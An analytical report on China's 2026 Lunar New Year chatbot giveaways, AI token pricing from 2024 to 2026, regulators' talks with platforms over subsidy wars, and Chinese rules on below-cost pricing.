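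### What the talks changed

The talks of May and July 2025 did not end the delivery war, but the companies might have spent even more if SAMR had not intervened. The war's continuation therefore does not prove Trivium China's stronger claim that the warnings had no effect.

The retreat in 2026 does not show that official pressure eventually worked, either. By then the companies had been through an inquiry, hostile articles in the state press, new pricing rules and the draft on subsidies, all within a few months. They had also lost a great deal of money, which gave them good reason to stop discounting even without regulatory pressure. SAMR had summoned all the main rivals, so there was no similar company outside the talks to compare them with. Officials also tend to call a talk when discounting is at its worst, and some decline is likely then anyway.

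*Can Administrative Inspections and Administrative Talks Improve Platform Regulation?* (Liu Ruoxuan and Fan Bo, 2023), a study of ride-hailing, comes closer to a controlled test. It compares an inspection of ride-hailing companies in September 2018, after the murders of two passengers, with a talk in November 2019. Liu and Fan scored about 164,000 posts on the social network Weibo from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and looked for jumps at the two dates. For Didi, the market leader, the score of posts about safety rose by 0.29 at the inspection and by 0.25 at the talk. After the talk, the score fell by about 0.04 a month relative to its earlier trend, enough to cancel the gain in about six months.

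Public sentiment improved significantly after the talk toward only one of four smaller companies, and toward none when Liu and Fan compared them with companies that officials had not summoned. Sentiment toward all four improved after the inspection, but so did sentiment toward companies that nobody had inspected. Liu and Fan interpret that as a spillover, but it could equally mean that the public mood was recovering from the murders. They did not measure what the companies did, and a talk about passenger safety may work differently from one about discounts.

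No available figure shows what each food delivery company would have spent without the talks. The closest is Alibaba's 50-billion-yuan subsidy plan for Taobao Flash Sale, but CCTV's combined total does not show whether Alibaba kept to it. Alibaba also announced the plan after the first talk, so the plan may already have reflected SAMR's warning.

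## User subsidies and the Lunar New Year giveaways

A food-delivery company that pays for a customer's meal can hope to earn a commission on the next one. A chatbot company is less likely to earn money from a user later, because the chatbot is still free after the giveaway ends. Only 9.8% of AI users had paid for an AI tool, according to a Tencent Research Institute survey released in May and cited in Xinhua's *Singles' Day delivers AI services into Chinese shopping carts* (2026). A company that spends billions of yuan on such users must expect to earn the money back in some other way.

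The Asia Society describes the goal as becoming the "default AI entrance", the AI app that people open first when they need something. The owner of that app can earn from whatever its users go on to buy. It also collects records of what they ask for and choose, which help it improve its models.

Alibaba had the most to sell. On 15 January it connected Qwen to its delivery, travel, ticketing, grocery and payment services, according to RealTime Mandarin's *AI agents compete in Spring Festival marketing push*. Customers who ordered a free drink through Qwen also saw how it pays through Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and could buy the next drink with a single tap. Ant said that users of Alipay's AI payment service passed 100 million over the holiday, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026). The free drinks probably helped,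 but the figure does not show by how much.

The companies also wanted to attract people who had never used a chatbot, especially older people and those in smaller cities. Caixin reported that nearly half of the orders placed through Qwen came from county-level towns, and that 49% of participants in Tencent's giveaway lived in third-tier cities or smaller places.

### The WeChat precedent

At Tencent's annual meeting in January, chairman Pony Ma announced the giveaway for the company's chatbot, Yuanbao, and said he hoped to recreate the success of WeChat's red envelopes, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes!* (2026).

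In 2015 Tencent gave away cash during the televised New Year gala to people who shook their phones on a signal. Viewers shook them 11 billion times in five hours, according to the business school IMD. Users had to link a bank card to WeChat to withdraw the money or send some to a friend, which set up their accounts for payments. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, compared the campaign to the attack on Pearl Harbor. The next year Alibaba outbid Tencent for the gala, paying $41 million, and joined more than 40 sponsors in giving away another $123 million through Alipay.

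The 2015 campaign was a considerable success for Tencent, which bought its way into a mobile payments market that Alibaba had led, but it did not drive Alibaba out. IMD still calls Alipay Alibaba's "dominant payment platform" in its account of 2016, and both services are widely used today. RealTime Mandarin therefore overstates the result when it writes that the campaign secured WeChat's dominance of mobile payments "overnight".

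Even that may be hard to repeat with a chatbot. A payment app becomes more useful as more of a user's friends and local shops adopt it, so each person who joined for a red envelope gave others a reason to join, but a chatbot answers questions equally well if nobody else in the family has it. Tencent tried to connect Yuanbao's users to one another. Sun (2026) reports that Ma said Yuanbao would get a new social feature drawing on users' existing relationships. The company also rewarded people for sharing the giveaway with friends.

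Many chatbot users also use more than one app. China's AI apps had 499 million monthly users by May 2026, according to QuestMobile, a research firm, in figures published by TechNode (2026). Doubao had 382 million, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. These add up to 679 million, so at least 180 million are repeat counts of people who use more than one of the three. Many people also keep two payment apps, but a payment app holds their money and a link to their bank account, which gives them some reason to return to it, whereas trying another chatbot requires at most a download.

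Sun's *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway* (2026) therefore argues that Tencent's money cannot buy it a lasting advantage. The argument applies less well to Alibaba. If people use Qwen mainly to buy things, saved addresses and a connected wallet might keep them there even when another chatbot writes better answers. Li Hao, the delivery driver, went back to Doubao after his free tea, which suggests they might not, but he is only one customer.

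### The four campaigns

Baidu began the giveaways on 26 January with 500 million yuan in red envelopes for Ernie users, and became the AI partner of Beijing television's New Year gala. Tencent followed on 1 February with 1 billion yuan in cash, up to 10,000 yuan per person. Users could earn extra draws by completing tasks such as generating an image. Tencent also advertised Yuanbao in the countryside with loudspeaker trucks and slogans painted on walls, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026).

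Alibaba's 3-billion-yuan campaign was the largest announced. On 6 February it started giving a 25-yuan milk tea voucher to anyone who updated the Qwen app or brought in a new user. More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted the vouchers. According to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026), people placed 5 million orders in the first five hours and 10 million in the first nine, and the app crashed. If every order used a full voucher, Alibaba spent 250 million yuan in those nine hours, a twelfth of the campaign's budget.

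The shops had little warning of how busy they would be. One owner told Chinese media that orders were several times the usual number, and many outlets closed because they were short of staff. Riders also ran late, and one complained that all of his deliveries were overdue and that he was disputing the penalties.

WeChat blocked links to the Qwen offer, citing its rules against rewarding people for sharing content. It also restricted links from Yuanbao, even though Tencent owns both WeChat and Yuanbao, so the restrictions did not affect only a competitor. They hampered Tencent's plan, which relied on friends passing the offer along.

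ByteDance, the national broadcaster's AI partner for the gala, waited for the event on 16 February. It offered Doubao users more than 100,000 prizes and cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan. The Information reported that the prizes included robots, drones and 3D printers. They also included the use of a Mercedes with a Doubao assistant, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). ByteDance said Doubao handled 1.9 billion interactions that day.

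Morgan Stanley estimated that the four companies spent more than 8 billion yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). It attributed over 5 billion of that to Alibaba, which had announced only 3 billion. Morgan Stanley calculated Alibaba's share by multiplying about 200 million orders by 25 yuan and adding some advertising costs. But the orders included eggs and plane tickets as well as drinks, and it is unlikely that every order used a full voucher. The vouchers therefore probably cost Alibaba less than 5 billion yuan.

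The estimate for ByteDance is also rough. Morgan Stanley valued the company's prizes at about 1.5 billion yuan, or an average of roughly 15,000 yuan each, which seems high given that some were smart speakers.

Much larger sums appear online. Chinascope's *Massive Lunar New Year Promotions Boost Chinese AI Apps* puts the spending of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance at "tens of billions of yuan". This may be a translation error, because Chinese counts large amounts in *yi*, units of 100 million. Alibaba's 30 *yi* are 3 billion yuan, but a careless translator can easily write 30 billion.

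### How many people came

Caixin reported that 73.5 million people used Qwen and 78.7 million used Doubao on 7 February, the day after the tea offer opened. Michigan Public attributes the Qwen figure to QuestMobile. Alibaba had almost caught up with ByteDance, the market leader, in a day, though ByteDance had not yet started its own giveaway.

Another tracking firm, AICPB, counted far fewer Qwen users. Pan and Goh of Reuters reported its count on 25 February. The table compares AICPB's figures with those in Morgan Stanley's review.

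| Daily users, in millions | Morgan Stanley: before | Morgan Stanley: peak | AICPB: early February | AICPB: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 | 144.5 | about 25 | over 100 |
| Qwen | about 17 | 73.5 | under 10 | 30 |
| Yuanbao | about 7 | 40.5 | 20 | 50 |

AICPB's data show fewer than half as many users for Qwen at its peak as Morgan Stanley's data, but more for Yuanbao. AICPB's Yuanbao figure is close to Tencent's own claim of over 50 million. AICPB puts Qwen's peak on Lunar New Year's Eve, nine days later than in Morgan Stanley's data. Both datasets show large growth for all three apps, but they differ on whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second.

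The gap between company and outside figures is even wider for Baidu. The company said on 10 February that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled since its campaign began. Morgan Stanley found that Ernie never had more than 826,000 users in a day and that its user numbers had been falling all year. Both may be right, because the Asia Society describes Baidu's giveaway as tied to an assistant inside its search app, and a tracker that counts only the separate Ernie app would miss most of that assistant's users.

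Alibaba reported that 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features between 6 and 17 February. They gave the command "Qwen help me" 5 billion times. People placed only about 200 million orders over the holiday, or one for roughly every 25 commands, so the number of commands is a poor measure of purchases. About half of the orders were for drinks.

Most of the newcomers did not stay long in the app. Qwen's average daily use fell from 6.3 minutes a person to 3 minutes during the campaign. If that low point came on the day user numbers peaked, and the 17 million earlier users kept using the app as much as before, they would account for 107 million of the day's 220 million minutes. The 56.5 million newcomers would then have averaged about 2 minutes each.

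Morgan Stanley took the short visits as a sign that people came for the coupons. Short visits are less worrying for a shopping assistant than for a chatbot that people consult or talk to, because a good shopping assistant should be quick. Doubao's average fell much less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7, but ByteDance mostly gave away prizes and cash rather than things to order.

### How many stayed

Retention is the share of new users who still use a service after a given time. None of the trackers published this figure for people who joined because of a gift, so most claims about retention rest on total user numbers before and after the holiday.

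Yuanbao did badly by that measure. Its daily users fell almost back to their earlier level, according to Morgan Stanley, and AICPB also found that it dropped the most of the three. Doubao settled above its starting point. Qwen looked best in AICPB's data. It started the month with fewer than 10 million daily users, peaked at 30 million and had 22 million on 21 February, so it kept at least 60% of its gain.

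However, that was only five days after the peak, and Alibaba was still subsidising users with vouchers, which it extended several times, until 3 March. Morgan Stanley therefore did not treat Qwen's numbers as real retention. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) also found only a modest decline for Qwen, using data from a third firm, MoonFox, but it appeared on 27 February, when the vouchers were still valid.

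Chinascope, citing a report in the Epoch Times, puts retention after 30 days at 12–13%, which is the most precise figure but also the least reliable. It attributes the figure to unnamed "industry data". The report dates from 28 February, only 22 days after Alibaba launched its tea offer and 12 days after the gala, so nobody could yet have measured 30-day retention for either. The figure may be a forecast or an average for other apps.

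Data from the spring are more informative because the vouchers had expired. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) found that Qwen grew faster than any other large app from January to March, while Doubao had about twice as many monthly users as the next app. By May, QuestMobile counted 167 million users for Qwen. RealTime Mandarin had put the number at around 30 million at the end of 2025, when Doubao had 172 million and DeepSeek 145 million.

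Qwen's usage did not collapse when the free tea ended, but it is less clear how much the app gained, because the Asia Society reported that it already had more than 100 million monthly users before the campaign. Depending on the starting figure, Qwen had added either about 137 million monthly users by May or fewer than 67 million. Monthly figures also overstate regular use of a shopping app, since they include people who open it once to use a coupon.

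Qwen would probably have grown even without the giveaway, since QuestMobile found that the number of people using AI apps rose by 85.4% in a year. DeepSeek, which did not hand out red envelopes, offers a rough comparison. It fell from 145 million users to 130 million while Qwen and Doubao grew. The gifts may have drawn people away from it, but DeepSeek had also not released the new model that many expected over the holiday.

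Model quality can matter more than giveaways. Yuanbao's daily users had earlier increased tenfold within a week after Tencent added DeepSeek's model to the app, according to Caixin Global. The 2026 red envelopes increased daily users about sixfold by Morgan Stanley's figures, but most of the new users left.

### What a lasting user costs

Alibaba announced a budget of 3 billion yuan, or about 23 yuan for each of the 130 million people who used Qwen's shopping features. If one in five of them stays, Alibaba will have spent about 115 yuan per lasting user. This figure depends heavily on the retention rate, which nobody outside Alibaba knows. The table also includes Morgan Stanley's estimate of 5 billion yuan, which covers a slightly longer period.

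| Share of users who stay | Cost per lasting user if Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan | Cost if it spent 5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 462 yuan | 769 yuan |
| 12.5% | 185 yuan | 308 yuan |
| 20% | 115 yuan | 192 yuan |
| 40% | 58 yuan | 96 yuan |

This calculation assumes that all 130 million people were new and came for the gifts, but some had used Qwen before. If 30 million had, Alibaba gained only 100 million people, and at a retention rate of one in five, each lasting user cost 150 yuan instead of 115. The cost is higher still if some of the new users would have tried Qwen without a voucher. But Alibaba spent part of the money on orders through its own delivery and travel services, which may have gained customers too.

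Subscriptions would recover the subsidy of 115 yuan per lasting user only slowly. Qwen's cheaper paid plan cost 19 yuan a month in September, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. In Tencent's survey, about a tenth of AI users had ever paid for any AI tool. If a tenth of Qwen's lasting users bought the plan, Alibaba would take in 1.90 yuan a month per lasting user and need about five years to earn back the subsidy, before any other costs.

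Those other costs are an important difference from WeChat's red envelopes, because a payment app spends very little on each additional transaction. Every token a chatbot produces uses processors and electricity, as Ding Ding of the telecoms company China Unicom pointed out to Xinhua, so a free user who stays keeps costing the operator money.

Shopping is the more promising source of income. If Alibaba earned 2 yuan per order, it would recover the 115 yuan it had spent on a user after 58 orders, counting only orders it would not otherwise have received. A user who now orders lunch through Qwen instead of the Taobao app brings in no extra income, unless they would soon have switched to Doubao.

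The case for the subsidy therefore rests largely on each company's fear of losing customers to another company's assistant, and each can weaken the effect of its rivals' gifts by offering its own. The carmakers described earlier faced a similar dilemma, but they were dividing a fixed number of buyers, whereas the chatbot companies were also bringing in people who had never used AI. Chen, the analyst who compared the campaigns to the payment war, thinks that war helped Chinese e-commerce grow quickly.

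### After the talk

SAMR's talk on 13 February did not visibly interrupt the campaigns. ByteDance's gala giveaway went ahead. On 17 February Qwen said it would extend its promotions, according to Caixin, and Alibaba then kept the vouchers going for another two weeks. Baidu's campaign was due to run until 12 March. Tencent's ended on 17 February according to Caixin's timeline, but on 23 February according to a March report by Wallstreetcn.

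Alibaba announced more AI giveaways four days after SAMR's warning, so it probably did not think the warning was about them. SAMR had not told any company to stop, so Alibaba was not necessarily defying it.

By early December 2026, no Chinese company appears to have run another chatbot giveaway on the scale of February's. Alibaba instead introduced paid plans for Qwen's office assistant in August, costing up to 1,499 yuan a year, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans* (2026). In September it offered students and teachers about half off two Qwen plans for six months.

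The promotion most like the free tea giveaway came on 2 November, before the Singles' Day shopping festival. Li Jiaqi, a well-known livestreamer, offered a month of QwenWork, Alibaba's office assistant, for 0.01 yuan instead of 28, and sold about 100,000 memberships in half an hour. Those memberships included about 2 trillion tokens (Zheng, 2026, *多家大模型厂商“双11”5折促销Token*). Yicai Global's *Top Chinese Livestreamer Sells Two Trillion Tokens for Alibaba* (2026) gives the figure as 20 trillion in one place, but that was the amount on offer.

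A column on the Chinese technology site DoNews compared the offer to the small samples that cosmetics brands use to attract customers who may later buy the full-size product. Alibaba gave up 2.8 million yuan in list-price revenue, less than a thousandth of its New Year budget, though it may also have paid Li a fee. It intended to start charging for the service the following month, so it will learn fairly soon how many people will pay 28 yuan for it. Other AI companies sold subscriptions at half price on Singles' Day itself, as part of a wider trade in discounted tokens.

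These promotions are smaller than February's and easier to justify commercially, but SAMR's warning may not be the reason. In May, Zhu already attributed the move towards charging to rising costs. The holiday giveaways were also seasonal, so their absence in spring and summer is unsurprising. The next Lunar New Year, on 6 February 2027, will be the first good opportunity to see whether the companies have changed their approach.

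## Token prices from 2024 to 2026

Buyers of tokens often pay separate rates for input, cached input and output. Tencent's online store for AI models bills this way, according to Tencent Cloud's *Billing Mode*. Input includes the standing instructions that a developer puts before each question. Output usually costs several times more than input, because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

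Sellers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and whose intermediate results the seller has kept. This discount matters because a chatbot's model processes the whole conversation again each time the user adds to it. If ten successive messages and replies add 1,000 tokens each, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total rather than 10,000.

MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, charged 2.1 yuan per million input tokens and 8.4 yuan per million output tokens in August 2026, according to Yicai's *部分国产大模型调用量暴涨6800%* (2026). If it charged a tenth of the input rate for cached text, a job in which a programming assistant read a million tokens and wrote 20,000 would cost 2.27 yuan with nothing cached and 0.57 yuan with 90% of the input cached.

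But the customer has to trust the seller's count. Wang Yuntao is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. In *词元该如何定价?* (Wang, 2026), he complains that some sellers find 90% of a customer's input in the cache but bill as if they had found only 10%. In the example, that would raise the bill from 0.57 to 2.08 yuan with no change in advertised prices.

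In August 2026 DeepSeek also began charging more at busy times. At those times its V4 models cost 27 yuan per million output tokens instead of 6, and 0.3 yuan per million cached input tokens instead of 0.025, according to Securities Daily's *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费?* (2026). Customers can still run less urgent work cheaply in quiet hours.

### What makes tokens cheaper

Wang writes that most of the cost of a token is the wear on the chips and the electricity to run them. One way to reduce this cost is to use only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but used only 21 billion of them for each token. Wang compares this to answering a question by reading only the relevant pages of an encyclopedia.

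Caching saves work too, and so does processing many customers' requests together. A seller can also lower its cost per token by keeping its machines busier. Suppose a server costs 100 yuan an hour to own and run, and can process up to 100 million tokens in that time. If customers use a quarter of its capacity, a million tokens cost the seller 4 yuan. If they use 80%, a million tokens cost 1.25 yuan.

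*词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (Ouyang and Huang, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which lower costs allow lower prices, which attract more use, which spreads the fixed costs further. But more use spreads the fixed costs only when there is spare capacity. If the servers are full at three in the afternoon, serving another customer then requires buying another server, while serving the same customer at three in the morning costs little more than the electricity. This difference in cost is the reason for peak pricing.

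A company can also cut its price without cutting its costs, by accepting a smaller margin or a loss. It is not possible to tell from a price list alone whether the company's costs fell.

### The first price war

DeepSeek started the 2024 price war by offering V2 at one yuan per million input tokens. The larger companies followed within just over two weeks. ByteDance priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens and said this was 99% below the industry average (Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*). Alibaba then cut the prices of some Qwen models by up to 97%, and hours later Baidu made two lighter versions of Ernie free for business users.

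The voice-recognition company iFlytek joined the price war the next day, charging 0.21 yuan per 10,000 input tokens. That is 21 yuan per million, about 26 times ByteDance's rate. The gap was harder to notice because the companies quoted prices for different quantities of tokens.

In August 2024 the research firm Gartner said several Chinese sellers had cut API prices by more than 90%, but it expected very little short-term effect on businesses (*中国大语言模型启动价格战*, Gartner, 2024). Businesses had limited options for running AI, and few had got far enough with it to save much from cheaper tokens.

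### Rises and cuts in 2026

Chinese companies were raising token prices early in 2026, and by October the Beijing start-up Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had raised its prices three times. According to Securities Daily, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that higher prices were a return to normal commercial value and that prolonged competition on low prices was bad for the industry. Beijing makes a similar argument against involution, but Zhang was also defending his own company's price rise.

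Prices turned downward in late May, when DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% and the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%. Larger companies followed in June, as the table shows.

| When in 2026 | Company | In SAMR's February talk? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October | Zhipu | No | Raised prices three times |
| Late May | DeepSeek | No | Cut V4-Pro by 75% |
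| Late May | Xiaomi | No | Cut MiMo-V2.5 by up to 99% |
| June | ByteDance | Yes, through Douyin | Launched a video model at half the price of the standard version |
| June | Tencent | Yes | Cut one of its own models by nearly 70% |
| June | MiniMax | No | Halved the price of its new M3 models |
| June | Alibaba | Yes | Took 50% off Qwen3.7-Max for the 618 shopping festival |
| August | DeepSeek | No | Introduced higher rates at busy times |
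| By late August | Moonshot AI | No | Sold Kimi K3 at 100 yuan per million output tokens |

The June figures, which come from Jiang, reflect different kinds of discount. Alibaba ran a seasonal promotion, while ByteDance introduced a smaller, cheaper model and left the old one's price unchanged.

An unnamed technician quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) attributed falling prices to better caching, software tuned to Chinese chips, and cheaper chips and electricity. The technician also said that DeepSeek's V4 models need only 27% of the computing power of the previous generation. That could justify a price 73% below the older model's, but DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's own price by 75%, and that model presumably had most of the efficiency gain at launch. DeepSeek may have held back some of the saving at first, found other savings later, or accepted a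 smaller margin.

DeepSeek's peak rates more than reversed the cut for some customers. If the 75% cut applied to output, V4-Pro's output cost 24 yuan before May, slightly less than the peak rate of 27 yuan. Customers still got a large discount in off-peak hours.

Moonshot AI raised prices more with Kimi K3, whose output costs more than three times as much as its predecessor's. Prices were steadier after that, and list prices were largely unchanged in October's new releases.

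### Tokens on the shelf at Singles' Day

Online stores began selling tokens like ordinary merchandise that autumn. Alibaba's Tmall opened a section for them on 3 September, in time for the Singles' Day festival (Double 11), and JD.com added one too. The first discounts were small. JD.com cut the price of a month of Zhipu's basic programming plan from 118 yuan to 115, or 2.5%, according to Yicai's *Chinese LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness*.

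Tmall's token sales rose 450% on 20 October, the first day of its campaign. Yicai compares that day with the previous month's average, while a Tmall representative quoted in *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) compares it with the day before. The difference in baseline matters little because sales were tiny. By 23 October, Zhipu's Tmall store showed about 300 sales in total, and MiniMax's just over 100.

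Discounts later grew to as much as 50% on selected products from Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The largest reported sale was still Li Jiaqi's 0.01-yuan QwenWork offer. Each monthly membership included roughly 20 million tokens, so a buyer paid about 0.0005 yuan per million tokens, compared with about 1.40 yuan at the regular membership price of 28 yuan.

### How the average price doubled

CAICT published its own price figures on 23 October. The average price for Chinese models rose 97.9%, from 6.8 yuan per million tokens in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Ifeng Tech's *一天烧掉500万亿词元,价格还涨了近一倍* (2026) confirms that CAICT's monitoring ran from January to August, although the 2026 figure is sometimes described as a first-half average.

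CAICT calls these "normalised" prices. According to the news site The Paper, in *信通院报告:大模型价格回升明显,词元价格翻倍* (2026), CAICT converts the companies' different ways of charging to a common basis to make them comparable. The article does not give the formula, but figures from CAICT's 2025 monitoring suggest one. Software Engineering 3.0 Era's summary of that monitoring, in *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*, gives prices of 33.7 yuan for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 70 yuan for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

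Both numbers match a blended price weighted three parts input to one part output and converted at 7 yuan to the dollar. OpenAI charged $1.75 for input and $14 for output, so the blended price is (3 × 1.75 + 14) / 4 = $4.81, or 33.7 yuan. Anthropic charged $5 and $25, which blends to $10, or 70 yuan. Two matches this close are unlikely to be a coincidence, though CAICT may have changed its method for 2026.

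By that formula, MiniMax's August price was about 3.7 yuan, well below even the 2025 average. Kimi K3's price must exceed 25 yuan, because its output rate alone contributes that much. A few models like Kimi K3 can raise the average a lot while others stay cheap or get cheaper. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be.

| Model | Price in late 2025, yuan | Share of tokens sold | Price in 2026, yuan | Share of tokens sold |
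|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 70% | 1 | 80% |
| Mid-range | 6 | 20% | 5 | 15% |
| Flagship | 12 | 10% | 34 | 5% |

Weighted by what customers bought, the average price fell from 3.80 to 3.25 yuan, because two of the three models became cheaper and customers moved towards the cheapest. The third model's price rose enough to double the simple average of the three prices, from 6.67 to 13.33 yuan.

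Securities Daily attributes most of the increase to flagship models and reports that prices for light models and basic open ones did not rise nearly as much. It is less clear whether customers also moved towards cheaper models. The newspaper's sources describe businesses that have built AI into their daily work and care more about reliability than price, a preference that would push the weighted average up.

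CAICT's average is also a poor guide to what people pay. For 2025, at least, its staff collected prices by hand from the sellers' published documents, which leaves out negotiated discounts and subscription plans. In May 2026 China Telecom sold households monthly plans of 10, 40 and 80 million tokens for 9.9, 29.9 and 49.9 yuan, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition (2026). That is 0.62 to 0.99 yuan per million tokens. Some local governments reduce the cost further. In October Nanjing promised vouchers to repay part of the token bill for certain AI companies and researchers, Securities Daily reports.

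Most tokens used in China may have no list price. CAICT estimated that businesses would use about 2,000 trillion tokens through public clouds in the first quarter of 2026, or about 22 trillion a day, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026). China as a whole was using more than 140 trillion a day in March. The two counts may not cover exactly the same usage, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the rest went to free chatbots and companies' own use.

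Chinese models also became faster, generating an average of 78 tokens per second in August, twice the 2025 average. Almost all the models CAICT monitored could take in at least 200,000 tokens at once, compared with fewer than a fifth at the end of 2025. Some of the price increase therefore paid for better models. Customers who need only short answers to simple questions gain little from these improvements, but they can still buy a light model.

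Foreign models remained far more expensive, at about 117.8 yuan on the same basis, nearly nine times the Chinese average. That figure covers typical models released in 2026, so it probably gives a lot of weight to new flagships and little to older, cheaper models still on sale.

### Whether the price war is over

Ifeng Tech declared the price war over in the headline of its article on CAICT's figures, and in November an article on the technology site TMTPost reached the same conclusion. But on 5 November the Japanese broker Daiwa said its token price index had fallen by about 25% since August, according to Zhitong Finance's *大和:中国AI Token价格战或重塑行业价值分配* (2026). Daiwa expected a token price war to slow model companies' revenue growth.

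These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the figures cover different periods. CAICT compared the second half of 2025 with the first eight months of 2026, while Daiwa's figures start in August. If Chinese prices had doubled and then fallen by a quarter between August and November, they would still be about 50% higher than in late 2025.

They may also cover different companies. CAICT's 13.46 yuan is an average for Chinese models only. Zhitong Finance's account of Daiwa's research gives individual price falls only for American companies, 31% at OpenAI and 47% at Anthropic, averaged over several regions. The index could have fallen by a quarter with little change in Chinese prices, even though the headline refers to China.

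Daiwa attributes the decline mainly to additional low-priced models and more efficient computing. A cheap new model can lower an index without any change in the price of existing models, just as an expensive one raised CAICT's average. But Daiwa also sees customers moving work to cheaper models, which reduces what a seller earns per token. After a 25% fall in revenue per token, a company has to sell a third more tokens to earn the same revenue.

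The evidence suggests that Chinese companies stopped competing to offer their best models almost free but kept competing on the price of ordinary ones. The broker Orient Securities likewise wrote in October that prices were falling for interchangeable models, while those that reason well sold at a premium.

### Why a cheaper token can mean a bigger bill

The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind it uses multiplied by their prices, so it can change while the price list stays the same. DeepSeek's cost per task fell 35%, from $0.40 to $0.26, with no change in its token prices. If the mix of input, cached input and output tokens also stayed the same, its model must have needed 35% fewer tokens per task. Customers saved as much per task as they would have from a 35% price cut, but a token price index would show no change.

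A platform that charges less per token can still cost more to use. Wang cites a test in which different platforms used the same model to solve a school arithmetic puzzle, and one used ten times as many tokens as another. If that platform charged half as much per token, solving the puzzle there would still cost five times as much. The platforms' hidden instructions and their handling of earlier text account for some of the difference in token use.

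The amount of text in a token also varies. According to Lim, 10,000 iFlytek tokens held about 15,000 Chinese characters, or 0.67 tokens per character. People's Daily Overseas Edition says one to two tokens per character is typical. The same Chinese text could therefore take up to three times as many tokens with one model as with another, enough to offset a large difference in price per token.

AI agents carry out multi-step jobs such as writing and testing a program. The founder of a data-trading site told Securities Daily that an agent's task can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. If a company switched from chats to agents that used 10 times as many tokens, just as DeepSeek cut its price by 75%, it would pay two and a half times as much per task.

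### Whether the February talk moved token prices

Well-publicised token price changes in 2026 give no sign that SAMR's February talk raised prices. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which SAMR had summoned, all offered cheaper tokens in June, four months after the talk. The clearest price rises came from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which it had not summoned. If the talk had discouraged low prices, the summoned companies should have become more cautious than the others. However, the sample is small, and the summoned companies might have discounted even more without a warning.

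An indirect effect is harder to rule out, because Beijing's campaign against involution may have made it easier for a company to raise its prices and call that responsible, as Zhang Peng did. But the campaign was well under way before February, so even then the February talk would not be the cause.

Scarce computing power explains the rises better. China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, nearly four times the December figure. *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm’s Competitiveness*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, gives a daily figure of 100 billion for early 2024. Pan Helin, an expert adviser to the industry ministry, told Global Times in June that token supply and demand were out of balance. Customers also waited longer for the first word of an answer, 1.26 seconds in August compared with 0.78 in 2025, although CAICT attributes this partly to larger models and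 longer inputs.

DeepSeek's peak rates, in particular, look more like a response to a shortage of computing power than to a warning about low prices. DeepSeek charged more only when its machines were busiest and kept its lowest prices, which a company worried about SAMR would have raised. Its 75% price cut in May may have contributed to the shortage by attracting more customers.

New models are another cause. Moonshot AI could charge 100 yuan for Kimi K3's output because some customers considered it good enough to replace more expensive American models. In August, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) described Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as close to Anthropic's Claude on several kinds of task. GLM-5.2's output cost $4.40 per million tokens and Claude Sonnet 5's cost $10, so Zhipu could raise its price and still charge less than Anthropic.

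Foreign price cuts have since narrowed that room. OpenAI announced cuts of 80% and 20% on two of its models in August, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase for Sonnet 5. Liu argues that Chinese competition prompted these moves, which came too late to explain the Chinese cuts of May and June but could have affected Chinese prices in the autumn. By November Daiwa judged that Chinese models were still cheaper on average but no longer reliably the best value, which would make another round of price increases like Zhipu's harder to sustain.

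## When a free or very low price is unlawful

Chinese law sets no minimum price for tokens and does not ban free chatbots. Four sets of rules deal with selling below cost, but a low price breaks them only when combined with another factor, such as an intention to drive out rivals or pressure on merchants.

| Rules | Who can break them | What makes a below-cost price unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Price Law, Article 14 | Any business | It aims to squeeze out competitors or monopolise the market, and the sales disrupt normal business and do harm |
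| Anti-Monopoly Law, Article 22 | A business with a dominant market position | It has no good reason for the price |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law, Article 14 | A platform | It forces merchants to sell at that price, which disrupts competition |
| Platform pricing rules, in force since 10 April 2026 | A platform or a merchant on it | It aims to drive out competitors or monopolise the market, or a platform forces merchants to sell at that price |

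### Intention

Article 14 of the 1997 Price Law covers services as well as goods. A seller breaks it by selling below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise the market, if this also disrupts normal business and harms the state or other firms. The article exempts lawful markdowns of fresh, seasonal and overstocked goods.

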